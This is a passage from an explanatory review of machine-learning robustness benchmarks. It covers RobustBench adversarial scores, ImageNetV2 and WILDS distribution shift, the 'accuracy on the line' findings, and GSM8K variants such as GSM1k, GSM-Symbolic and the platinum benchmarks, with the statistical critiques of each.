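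This is a rough estimate from three insiders, and the attack targeted the model rather than human eyesight. But the estimate agrees with the curves, which came from separate evidence. Without the invalid images, the record model's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate rises to 96.5%. With or without those images, the model scores about 17 points below the human estimate.

### What the ranking hides

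Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, point out that the leaderboard entries differ in network design, training budget and synthetic data, so the ranking reflects resources as well as training method. A higher-ranked entry therefore may not be a better defence.

On the leaderboard, a March 2021 training method using one million synthetic images scores 56.7% on a small network and 64.6% on the largest network its developers tried. An October 2020 method scores 57.1% without additional photographs and 65.9% on the same type of network with them. Each gap is at least as large as the rise in the best score between October 2020 and July 2024.

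Pan and Yao compared more than 20 training methods on one small network, with the same training schedule and no extra data. The most robust method reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after about 7,000 seconds of training. A faster method called LIET reached 50.0% in about 2,600 seconds. A ranking by robust accuracy alone would put LIET lower and leave out its shorter training time, though many developers would give up half a point of accuracy to train that much faster.

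Pan and Yao also trained each model three times. One method, ELLE, averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25 points, a sign that its training sometimes collapses. A leaderboard that tests one finished model per entry cannot show this variation. They add that with hundreds of millions of synthetic images, the training data may resemble the test images so closely that robustness scores are too high.

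Bunzel measured how much accuracy robust models lose on ordinary images. RobustBench lists each model's accuracy on these images but gives readers little to compare it with. Across 98 models on the main leaderboard, this accuracy averages 87.5%, 12 points below the best ordinary model. The average loss is 7.6 points when each model is compared with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The second figure better isolates the effect of the defence, although about half of Bunzel's matches across all the leaderboards use a related network because nobody had published a result for the exact one.

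How much accuracy the 2024 leader loses on clean images depends heavily on which model it is compared with. It labels 93.7% of them correctly, about one percentage point less than the undefended network that RobustBench includes for reference. The best ordinary model gets 99.5%, so a company that chose the robust model instead would see roughly 12 times as many mistakes on clean images. Bunzel used only the AutoAttack column and so wrongly names a MeanSparse model as the most robust. The second column is meant to prevent this error.

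The attacks themselves also vary in quality. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each the same number of passes through the model. For every attack they plotted the model's accuracy against the size of the permitted change. They then compared the area under this curve with the area under the best curve they could build by taking the most successful attack on each image:

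optimality = (B − area for this attack) / (B − area for the best combination).

*B* is the area for an attack that never succeeds. Such an attack scores 0%, and one that always matches the best combination scores 100%.

The same attack could score very differently depending on which software library it came from. In one CIFAR-10 setting, the improved gradient attack inside AutoAttack scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in the popular library ART. ART's version restarted the attack five times by default and used up its budget. On ImageNet, the original version scored only 39.1% under a per-pixel limit, against 97.0% for another library's version, which used a different measure of error. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that a developer who picks a weak version may certify a model that a competent attacker could easily fool.

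RobustBench is less exposed to this problem because it runs the same code on every entry. In its main leaderboard's setting, the original versions of AutoAttack's gradient attacks scored above 97%. This is good evidence that RobustBench's scores for ordinary adversarially trained models are close to what the best known attacks would give.

### Tiny pixel changes and other failures

The best model on RobustBench still fails on about a quarter of the attacked images, so a better defence could still score clearly higher. But these failures all come from one kind of change to small photographs, which keeps every pixel within 8 steps of its original value. A real attacker doesn't have to stay within that limit and can put a sticker on an object, rotate the picture or shift its colours. RobustBench also doesn't cover attacks on chatbots, which mostly work through the wording of a request.

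Croce and colleagues regard robustness to tiny changes as necessary, but they warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in use. That seems right, and it makes a low score more informative than a high one. If invisible changes can flip a model's answers, an attacker with access to the model can easily exploit that, whereas a model that resists such changes may still be vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

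There is some evidence that robustness to deliberately chosen changes also helps models classify other images. Croce and colleagues tested their collection of models on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and on newly gathered images of the same classes. Models with higher robust accuracy generally did better on both, but they often had higher ordinary accuracy too, which could explain much of the pattern. The evidence is strongest for corrupted images, on which robust models clearly did better than standard ones, particularly when trained against changes limited in total size.

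Robust training can also make a model's stated confidence less reliable. Most of the models trained against changes within the per-pixel limit were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their stated confidence implied. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 points, compared with 4 points for an ordinary model. Rescaling the confidence values afterwards removed much of the difference, but not all. These models were also worse at showing low confidence on images outside their ten classes, such as house numbers and textures. A user who relies on confidence to decide which answers to check could therefore be worse off with the more robust model.

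## Newly collected photographs in ImageNetV2 and WILDS

ImageNet-C and RobustBench alter existing test photographs, but robustness can also be tested by collecting new ones. ImageNetV2, from 2019, is a second ImageNet test set, which its makers tried to collect in the same way as the first. WILDS, from 2020, departs further from the training data by testing models on images and text from hospitals, cameras, countries or people absent from that data. Models lost a lot of accuracy on both. The ImageNetV2 results also gave reason to doubt that a robustness ranking adds much to an ordinary accuracy ranking.

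### Repeating the collection of ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning models against the same ImageNet images, so high scores might partly reflect adaptation to those particular images. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original procedure for collecting images. They took candidate photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, the source of ImageNet's own test images, and chose ones uploaded during a similar period. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 candidates and asked them to pick the images that contained a named object. At least ten workers judged each image.

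An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who pick it. A clear picture of a dog will have a higher selection frequency than a picture of a dog half hidden behind a sofa. The researchers mixed some of the old test images into the grids to see how often workers picked them, then drew new images with a similar spread of frequencies. After removing wrongly labelled pictures by hand, they had 10,000 photographs, ten for each class.

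Every model did worse on ImageNetV2, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The accuracy of the leading model at the time fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. When an answer counted as correct if the right class was among a model's five best guesses, the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. Accuracy also fell by 3 to 15 points on a new CIFAR-10 test set built on the same principle.

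The ranking hardly changed, however. AlexNet came 64th on both ImageNet sets, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Each point of accuracy that models gained on the old ImageNet test set came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain was 1.7 points. This is strong evidence against the simplest kind of overfitting, in which later models improve mainly by adapting to the old images, because their lead should then have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out overfitting that lowers all models' accuracy on new images by about the same amount.

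### Why accuracy fell

Chance can't explain the drop, since random sampling of 10,000 images moves a score by only about one point either way. Recht and colleagues favour the explanation that the new photographs are slightly harder. They tested this by building two more sets from the same pool of candidates, changing only the rule for choosing images.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
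|---|---|---|
| Match the old set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets have correct labels, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them, about as much as between the best and worst convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. A small decision about cleaning the data can therefore change accuracy as much as years of work on models.

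The drop on the matched set is odd, because its images were chosen to match the old set's selection frequency of 0.71 and so should be no harder. Noise in the frequencies may be part of the reason. Ten votes give only a rough estimate, and Flickr searches return many poor pictures, so some images that seven out of ten workers picked would probably get fewer votes a second time. Choosing images by these noisy frequencies could therefore make the new set harder than the match suggests, and some of the drop would then come from the method of collection.

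The difficulty of the new photographs seems to lie largely in how models process them. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, the new images that were hardest for models had little effect on human accuracy, which is consistent with the human results on ImageNetV2 that Taori and colleagues cite.

### Effective robustness

Since more accurate models also do better on new photographs, Taori and colleagues proposed measuring only what accuracy doesn't explain. They fit a curve β to the scores of ordinary models, so that β(*x*) is the expected accuracy on the new data for a model with accuracy *x* on the old data. A model's effective robustness is

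ρ = new accuracy − β(old accuracy).

If β is the ImageNetV2 line above, a hypothetical model P that scores 80% on the old photographs has a predicted score of 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new ones. It actually scores 72%, so its effective robustness is 3.4 points. A second hypothetical model, Q, scores 85% on the old photographs and 74% on the new ones. Its predicted score was 74.2%, so its effective robustness is about zero, even though it labels more of the new photographs correctly than P does.

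A model can also score well on this measure even if its training made it worse overall. Taori and colleagues used neighbouring video frames to test models trained to resist deliberate attacks, like those on RobustBench. On one set of videos, these models averaged 6.7 points above the curve. But in a comparison of ResNet-50 networks with and without such training, the training lowered accuracy on the changed frames by 8.5 points. The researchers therefore recommend also reporting this change in accuracy, which they call relative robustness.

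Some authors calculate effective robustness differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as new accuracy divided by old accuracy, and warns that the two definitions can disagree when models differ in old accuracy. For example, a model exactly on the ImageNetV2 line has a ratio of 0.86 if its old accuracy is 80%, and 0.87 if its old accuracy is 85%. The second model gets a higher ratio, though both have exactly the new accuracy that the line predicts.

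Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models, including 86 designed or trained to be more robust. Few scored above the curve on newly collected photographs. Most of the exceptions had trained on much more data, and even they gained little. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 beat its predicted score by 2.1 points, while another trained on 300 million images fell 0.2 points short. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, though the method of comparison is still used.

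### Accuracy on the line

The pattern extends well beyond ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. The R² of a straight-line fit, where 1 is perfect, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years than the training images. Changing a network's size, training it for longer or cutting its training data moved it along the line but not off it. Even old methods that look up the most similar training images stayed on the CIFAR-10 line.

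The fit is closest after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the relationship is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = *a* · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + *b*.

Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each photograph has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill *s*, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − τ). If difficulties are normally distributed in both test sets, the equation above follows and the classifiers rank in the same order on both. They present this as an illustration, not as the true cause, but it shows that the line requires photographs that are hard for one classifier to be hard for the others too.

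Where accuracy on shifted data rises linearly with accuracy on ordinary data, models rank in nearly the same order on both, so the extra test adds little for someone choosing between them. The size of the drop still matters to a hospital or factory deciding whether even the best model is good enough. An accuracy of 72% may be too low where 83% was acceptable.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) found a similar pattern with image changes of gradually increasing strength. Larger models lost less accuracy, but with ordinary accuracy taken into account, size was somewhat negatively correlated with robustness (−0.36) in the one model family for which the paper gives a figure.

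Researchers still use ImageNetV2. In November 2026, *Bridging CLIP with DINO* reported that a new method for adapting CLIP during use scored 0.7 points higher on it than the strongest rival method. That gap is smaller than the sampling error of a single score, although comparing two methods on the same images is more precise than that error suggests. Li and colleagues raised the concern that web-trained models may already have seen images like those in ImageNet-C. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) extends this concern to tests of unfamiliar image styles.

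### Tumour images from an unseen hospital

ImageNetV2 is meant to differ from ImageNet as little as possible. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) wanted changes that users of AI would meet in practice, and worked with specialists to assemble ten datasets. They included only datasets in which the change substantially reduced accuracy, so WILDS can't show how common such losses are.

One dataset, Camelyon17-WILDS, consists of microscope images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. The slides are very large, so the researchers cut them into about 456,000 small squares. The model must predict whether the centre of each square contains any tumour tissue. Half of them do, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and a model can easily treat one hospital's colours as a property of the tissue.

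The training images come from three hospitals. Images from a fourth are used to choose settings, and 85,054 squares from the fifth make up the final test. The researchers picked the fifth because its images looked the most different. The table gives average accuracy over ten training runs for ordinary training and for three methods meant to help with unfamiliar sources.

| Training method | New images from the training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
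|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| CORAL (makes internal features similar across hospitals) | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% |
| IRM (looks for features that work the same way everywhere) | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO (concentrates on the hospital with the most error) | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% |

None of the special methods helped at the fifth hospital. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had reported a similar result on seven other datasets, where carefully run ordinary training matched or beat the methods designed for unfamiliar data.

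WILDS provides better evidence than ImageNetV2 on whether accuracy falls because the new images are harder or because they are unfamiliar. Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the loss came from unfamiliarity with that hospital's images.

Results at the fifth hospital also varied from one training run to the next, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The runs differed only in their random starting conditions, and results at the training hospitals and the fourth hospital did not predict which runs would do well at the fifth. Koh and colleagues therefore ask for ten runs per entry on this dataset instead of the usual three.

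### Scoring by the worst-served group

The tumour dataset uses average accuracy. For data that contain several known groups of people or places, WILDS often uses worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy a model has on any group:

worst-group accuracy = min(accuracy on group 1, …, accuracy on group *n*).

In the WILDS dataset of online comments, the task is to spot toxic comments, and each group consists of comments that mention one of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Koh and colleagues count toxic and harmless comments separately within each group because a model may learn to treat any mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. It would then catch the toxic comments but also flag many harmless ones.

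Ordinary training gave 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst group of comments, only slightly better than a coin toss, which would get 50%. Group DRO raised the worst-group accuracy to 70.0%, the one clear success for a specialized training method in WILDS.

Differences between groups can also depend on other changes in the data. In a WILDS dataset of satellite images, accuracy differed between world regions only when the researchers tested on images from later years than the training data. Worst-group accuracy can be noisy, however, because the lowest score may be based on few items. On the comments, its standard deviation across training runs was 3.6 points, compared with 0.1 for average accuracy.

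### Where the line breaks or reverses

The tumour images are also the clearest exception to accuracy on the line. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on the fifth hospital. Here, a buyer can learn something from a robustness test that they could not learn from ordinary accuracy. Part of the spread may come from the test, because its 85,054 squares come from only ten slides and many look alike. When the researchers imitated this on CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with near-copies, scores varied more.

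Random noise added to CIFAR-10 images was another exception, with an R² of only 0.44, but R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. The trend can therefore depend on technical details that few people would think to check. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data.

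Worst-group accuracy on familiar data can also be a poor guide. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined cases in which the link between a data source and the labels changes, and found no strong correlation between worst-group scores before and after the change. The result comes from five training runs, so it is weak evidence for any general rule.

Many of these benchmarks are meant to detect models that rely on shortcuts, or spurious correlations. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that if the shortcut still works in the new data, the benchmark can't detect models that rely on it.

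In a hypothetical example, model A identifies animals by their shape and is right 85% of the time on any background. Model B also uses the background, and is right 95% of the time when the background is typical for the animal and 50% of the time when it isn't.

| Photographs with the usual background | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (old data) | 85% | 90.5% |
| 80% (first new set) | 85% | 86% |
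| 20% (second new set) | 85% | 59% |

B leads on the old data and on the first new set, so accuracy seems to carry over. Only the second new set exposes the shortcut. On this view, a benchmark on which accuracy stays on the line may simply lack examples on which the shortcut fails.

The argument is persuasive for tests meant to detect shortcuts, but it has less force against ImageNetV2, which was built to test whether progress on ImageNet was real. A benchmark in which the shortcut always fails would also be misleading if most cows in the images the system will be used on are standing on grass.

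A second paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), offers evidence that averages hide such failures. The researchers trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and used a program to search the new data for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on the old data did worse. In one experiment, models trained on several collections of chest X-rays labelled 71,433 X-rays from another hospital system. Across all of these, the models' accuracies on old and new data had a correlation of 0.86, but on a subset of 55,000 (about 77%), the correlation was −0.60. The largest subset with a clear negative correlation was about 40% of the images from one hospital in the tumour data, but only 6% in a dataset where models train on photographs and paintings and are tested on sketches.

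A search for bad results is open to suspicion, so the researchers chose the items with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the items that most models got wrong showed only a weak trend, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. Still, if accuracy falls on 77% of the X-rays as models improve, it must rise steeply on the remaining 23% to produce the overall trend. The value of a better average therefore depends on which patients a hospital treats. The chosen subset contained somewhat more patients with certain abnormalities of the lining of the lungs, which is a useful lead, but a hospital couldn't use it to identify everyone at risk in advance.

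The preprint describes the positive correlation as "often" an artefact of combining different kinds of item, while the conference version says it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

### How far robustness measures agree

Tests of robustness can rank models differently, so the choice of test matters. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to edited images at best weakly predicted robustness on newly collected ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) make a broader comparison of 326 image models on three kinds of robustness. They measure accuracy under deliberate attack, on the corruptions of ImageNet-C, and on five datasets of images in other styles, including sketches and silhouettes. They divide each figure by the model's accuracy on clean photographs.

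A change in training that improves one of the nine qualities in the study does not always improve the others. Training on a larger version of ImageNet improved most of them, with a particularly clear gain on corrupted images, but it made transformers, a common type of network, less robust to attack. Training against attacks improved robustness to both attacks and changes of style, but significantly reduced ordinary accuracy. Models that first learned from unlabelled images, and then had only their last layer trained on ImageNet, handled changes of style better than conventionally trained models but did worse on most other qualities.

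Some of these results are harder to interpret because the robustness score divides accuracy by clean accuracy. If training against attacks lowers a model's clean accuracy from 80% to 70% while its accuracy on sketches stays at 35%, its robustness score rises from 0.44 to 0.50, although it recognises no more sketches. Some of the reported gain on changed styles may come from this effect, and a reader would need the raw accuracies to tell.

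## Maths questions reworded and corrected in GSM8K and its variants

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021, with 1,319 of them reserved for testing. A typical problem is to work out how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. According to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025), the best accuracy rose from about 34% when the set appeared to 96.8% by 2024.

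That rise may have occurred because language models learned to solve such problems, or because their training data contained these particular ones. It was also unclear whether the last few errors came from the models or from the answer key. Researchers have tried to find out by writing new problems, altering the old ones and correcting the faulty ones.

### New problems of the same kind

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built a new test set, GSM1k, to match GSM8K, as ImageNetV2 had been built to match ImageNet. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on the problems, which people wrote without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and made up a new one with a specified number of steps. Another person then solved it without seeing the answer, and the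 team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then removed some of these so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, leaving 1,205.

A copy of a dataset can easily turn out harder than the original, as ImageNetV2 did, so Zhang and colleagues compared the difficulty of the two sets. People who had to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, when GSM8K did not yet exist, also did about equally well on both sets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of them, GPT-2, got less than 1% right on either set, so its accuracy could hardly have fallen even if the new problems were harder.

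| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 points |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 points |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 71.9% | 73.5% | +1.6 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +3.8 points |

Of the 63 models in the full results, 17 fell by more than sampling error would usually explain, and two rose by as much. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did not. On ImageNetV2, nearly all models lost a similar amount and kept their order, but here the order changed. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct was three points ahead of Claude 3 Sonnet on the old problems and more than four points behind on the new ones.

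To test whether memorisation explained the drops in score, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a rather low probability. Its developers may have trained it on material derived from GSM8K, and other developers may have released whichever version of their model scored best on GSM8K. Either practice would raise the score without any test questions entering the training data.

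A model whose score drops may also still be able to solve problems it hasn't memorised. Phi-2 scored six points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still solved half of the GSM1k problems, none of which it could have seen.

Scale AI kept GSM1k private and promised to release it by June 2025. Publishing it lets others check the work but also exposes it to the kind of contamination it was built to detect. All the models tested date from mid-2024 or earlier, so their scores are now of historical interest.

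### The same problems with new numbers

Templates are a cheaper way to make new questions. In the Apple study *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. In one original question, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. The task is to work out how many balls were in the tube (14). A program fills in the blanks, subject to conditions such as the answer being a whole number. The researchers made 50 versions of each template, which gave them 5,000 questions, or 50 tests of 100 questions each.

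Changing the numbers in a question changes the right answer but not the steps needed to reach it, so a model that has mastered those steps should do about as well on every version. Because the answer changes, this is not a perturbation in the strict sense.

The researchers also made harder versions with extra conditions, and a set called GSM-NoOp in which each question contains a sentence meant to be irrelevant to the answer.

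| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

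Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Extra conditions make a problem harder for anyone, so scores on those problems measure capability more than robustness.

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that every model did worse when the names and numbers were changed, but o1-mini scored slightly higher on the changed questions than on the 100 originals. Some of the published scores for small models look like copying errors. For example, two versions of Gemma 7B got 50% and 33% of the original questions right, but both scored 25.6% on the new ones.

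Based on these results, the researchers suggested that language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated solution steps from their training data. Both the paper and the objections to it became widely known.

### Chance, larger numbers and reasoning

Part of the original argument was that scores varied so much between the 50 tests. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst were more than 12 points apart. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) replied that a test of 100 questions always gives noisy results. If a model has a chance *p* of answering each of *n* questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is

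√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.79 and *n* = 100, this simple model predicts a standard deviation of about 4 points. Gemma's scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 3 points, probably because some templates were easy in nearly every version and others were hard.

The variation still shows that the model's success depends on the numbers in the question. But this could be due to arithmetic mistakes, which even a person who understands the problem can make. GSM-Symbolic doesn't separate choosing the right steps from doing the sums, so it can't show that a model fails to reason.

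The sums had also become harder. In the toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500, compared with 62 in the original, and the number of balls ranges from 85 to 200, compared with 14. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how often two small models would get all three sums in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6% with numbers close to the original and 82.1% with the template's numbers. This drop of 4.5 points is close to the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the estimated drop was only 0.8 points, and its accuracy on the benchmark hadn't dropped at all. Both results fit the explanation well, but one template isn't enough to confirm it.

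Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked all 100 templates. They measured the size of the numbers in a question by adding up their logarithms:

γ = log₁₀ *n*₁ + log₁₀ *n*₂ + …

For the original toy problem, which uses the numbers 31, 8, 9 and 62, γ is about 5.1. If a new version has 60 blocks, 40 animals, 50 rings and 250 toys in all, γ is about 7.5. The numbers in the new questions were larger overall, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues intended.

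Długosz and colleagues then reran 20 of the original models, all with openly available weights, and fitted this equation to each one's answers:

log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* · (1 if the question is new, 0 if original) + *c* · γ + *u*.

Here *u* is the difficulty of the template, which an original question shares with its 50 new versions. If *b* is clearly below zero, the model does worse on new questions for some reason other than larger numbers. Even without the γ term, only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. Larger numbers accounted for half of these changes.

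The eight models also answered the questions in four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short computer program instead of a written solution. For five of the eight, the change was no longer significant in any of these formats, so their deficit under the original prompt is poor evidence of a general inability to reason.

The other 12 models may also have had a deficit, because with only 100 templates, a real drop of a few points can easily miss significance. If there were no effect, about one model in 20 would be expected to reach significance by chance. Eight did, so some of these models probably did do better on the familiar versions.

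In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions. They prefer a test that treats the score on the 100 original questions as exact, and they doubt that extensive significance testing adds much to their argument. Their doubt is hard to accept when the argument depends on drops of a few points.

### Sentences that should not matter

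The drops on GSM-NoOp are far too large for any of these explanations to account for. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, repeated this test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its questions, so the researchers had Opus write a distracting sentence for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, and 945 of the altered questions were usable. On these, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. The researchers then used another model, GPT-5.5, to check the added sentences, and it classified only 117 as irrelevant. On those 117 questions,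 the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

Many of the rejected sentences could reasonably change the answer. In one, a review had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-pointers as two-pointers, which would lower his total. A model that adjusts the total is arguably correct, and the answer key is wrong.

However, the filter used a language model to identify ambiguous sentences, so it may have rejected exactly those that confuse language models, including some that wouldn't confuse a careful person. When Opus did the filtering, its results often differed from GPT-5.5's, with one model accepting 36% of the sentences and the other 12%. The losses were negligible with either filter, but 117 questions are too few to rule out a loss of several points, and nobody has tested people on the same questions.

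Ambiguous wording also doesn't explain all the failures from 2024. One question asks for a total number of kiwis, which clearly includes the small ones. In another, the shopper wants to know what to pay now, and o1-preview applied last year's lower prices. The fairest reading is that GSM-NoOp revealed a real weakness in the 2024 models but exaggerated it by an unknown amount, and that there is no good evidence of a large weakness of this kind in the 2026 models.

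### Removing the faulty questions

Mistakes in an answer key matter little while models get half the questions wrong, but once models score 95%, those mistakes can outnumber the models' own errors. Vendrow and colleagues wanted tests on which a perfect score is possible, so they cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks and called the results "platinum" benchmarks.

Researchers gave every question to several leading models and checked by hand any question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong official answers and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. One contradictory GSM8K question begins with ten cattle stalls and later has twenty.

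| Benchmark | Questions sampled | Removed or corrected | Average errors per model before | Average errors per model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

The paper's introduction gives the share of faulty GSM8K questions as 5%, but 27 out of 300 is 9%. The researchers removed 86 of 250 reading questions sampled from another benchmark.

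In the GSM8K row, cleaning removed or corrected 27 questions but lowered the average number of errors by only about five, so a typical model had given the official answer to most of the faulty questions. The models may have read the muddled questions the way their writers did, or they may have remembered the answers. The counts are consistent with both explanations.

Each of the 24 models got at least one of the 274 remaining GSM8K questions wrong, so not all the errors came from the answer key. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini made one error each, two versions of GPT-4o made four and seven, and Mistral Small made 19. A model that was reliable at arithmetic could still be unreliable at other tasks. For example, o3-mini got 35 of 164 questions wrong on one reading benchmark. These models date from early 2025 or before and newer ones have replaced them, but the faults in the original GSM8K remain.

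Some of the errors followed a pattern. Three models named the first event more than 85% of the time when asked which of two events happened second. An older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made the same error in about 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. An average over a few hundred mixed questions would hide such a pattern, though a user who knows about it can easily guard against it.

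The method misses bad questions to which all the models gave the official answer, because nobody reviewed those. Vendrow and colleagues also admit that the cleaned samples are too small to distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails 1% of the time.

### Scoring each question by its worst version

Average accuracy on reworded questions does not show whether a model fails on the same questions each time. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in three wordings and gets 90%, 88% and 86% right, an average of 88%. If the 14 questions it misses in the third wording include all those it misses in the other two, it gets 86% right in all three. If it never misses the same question twice, it misses 36 questions once each and gets 64% right in all three. If its errors are independent, the expected share right in all three is 0.90 × 0.88 × 0.86, or about 68%.

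*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad set of tests from Stanford University known as HELM, avoids this problem by taking a model's worst result on each question over several versions of it, such as one with typing errors. With *s*(*i*, *v*) as the score on version *v* of question *i*, the robustness score is

(1/*n*) · Σᵢ minᵥ *s*(*i*, *v*).

In the example, this is the share of questions that the model gets right in all three wordings, somewhere between 64% and 86%. It is similar to the worst-case score on RobustBench but milder, because HELM's makers choose the versions in advance and don't search for one that a particular model gets wrong.

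Under this rule, adding another version of a question can lower the score but never raise it, so a result over three wordings can't be compared with one over ten. If a model's answers are partly random, the score also falls with each extra attempt, even when the wording makes no difference.

### Whether robustness comes with accuracy

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, question whether robustness needs separate tests. They argue that once a model has mastered a task, it gives the same answer however the question is worded. Robustness would then depend mostly on how hard the task is for the model, and would develop on its own as models improve.

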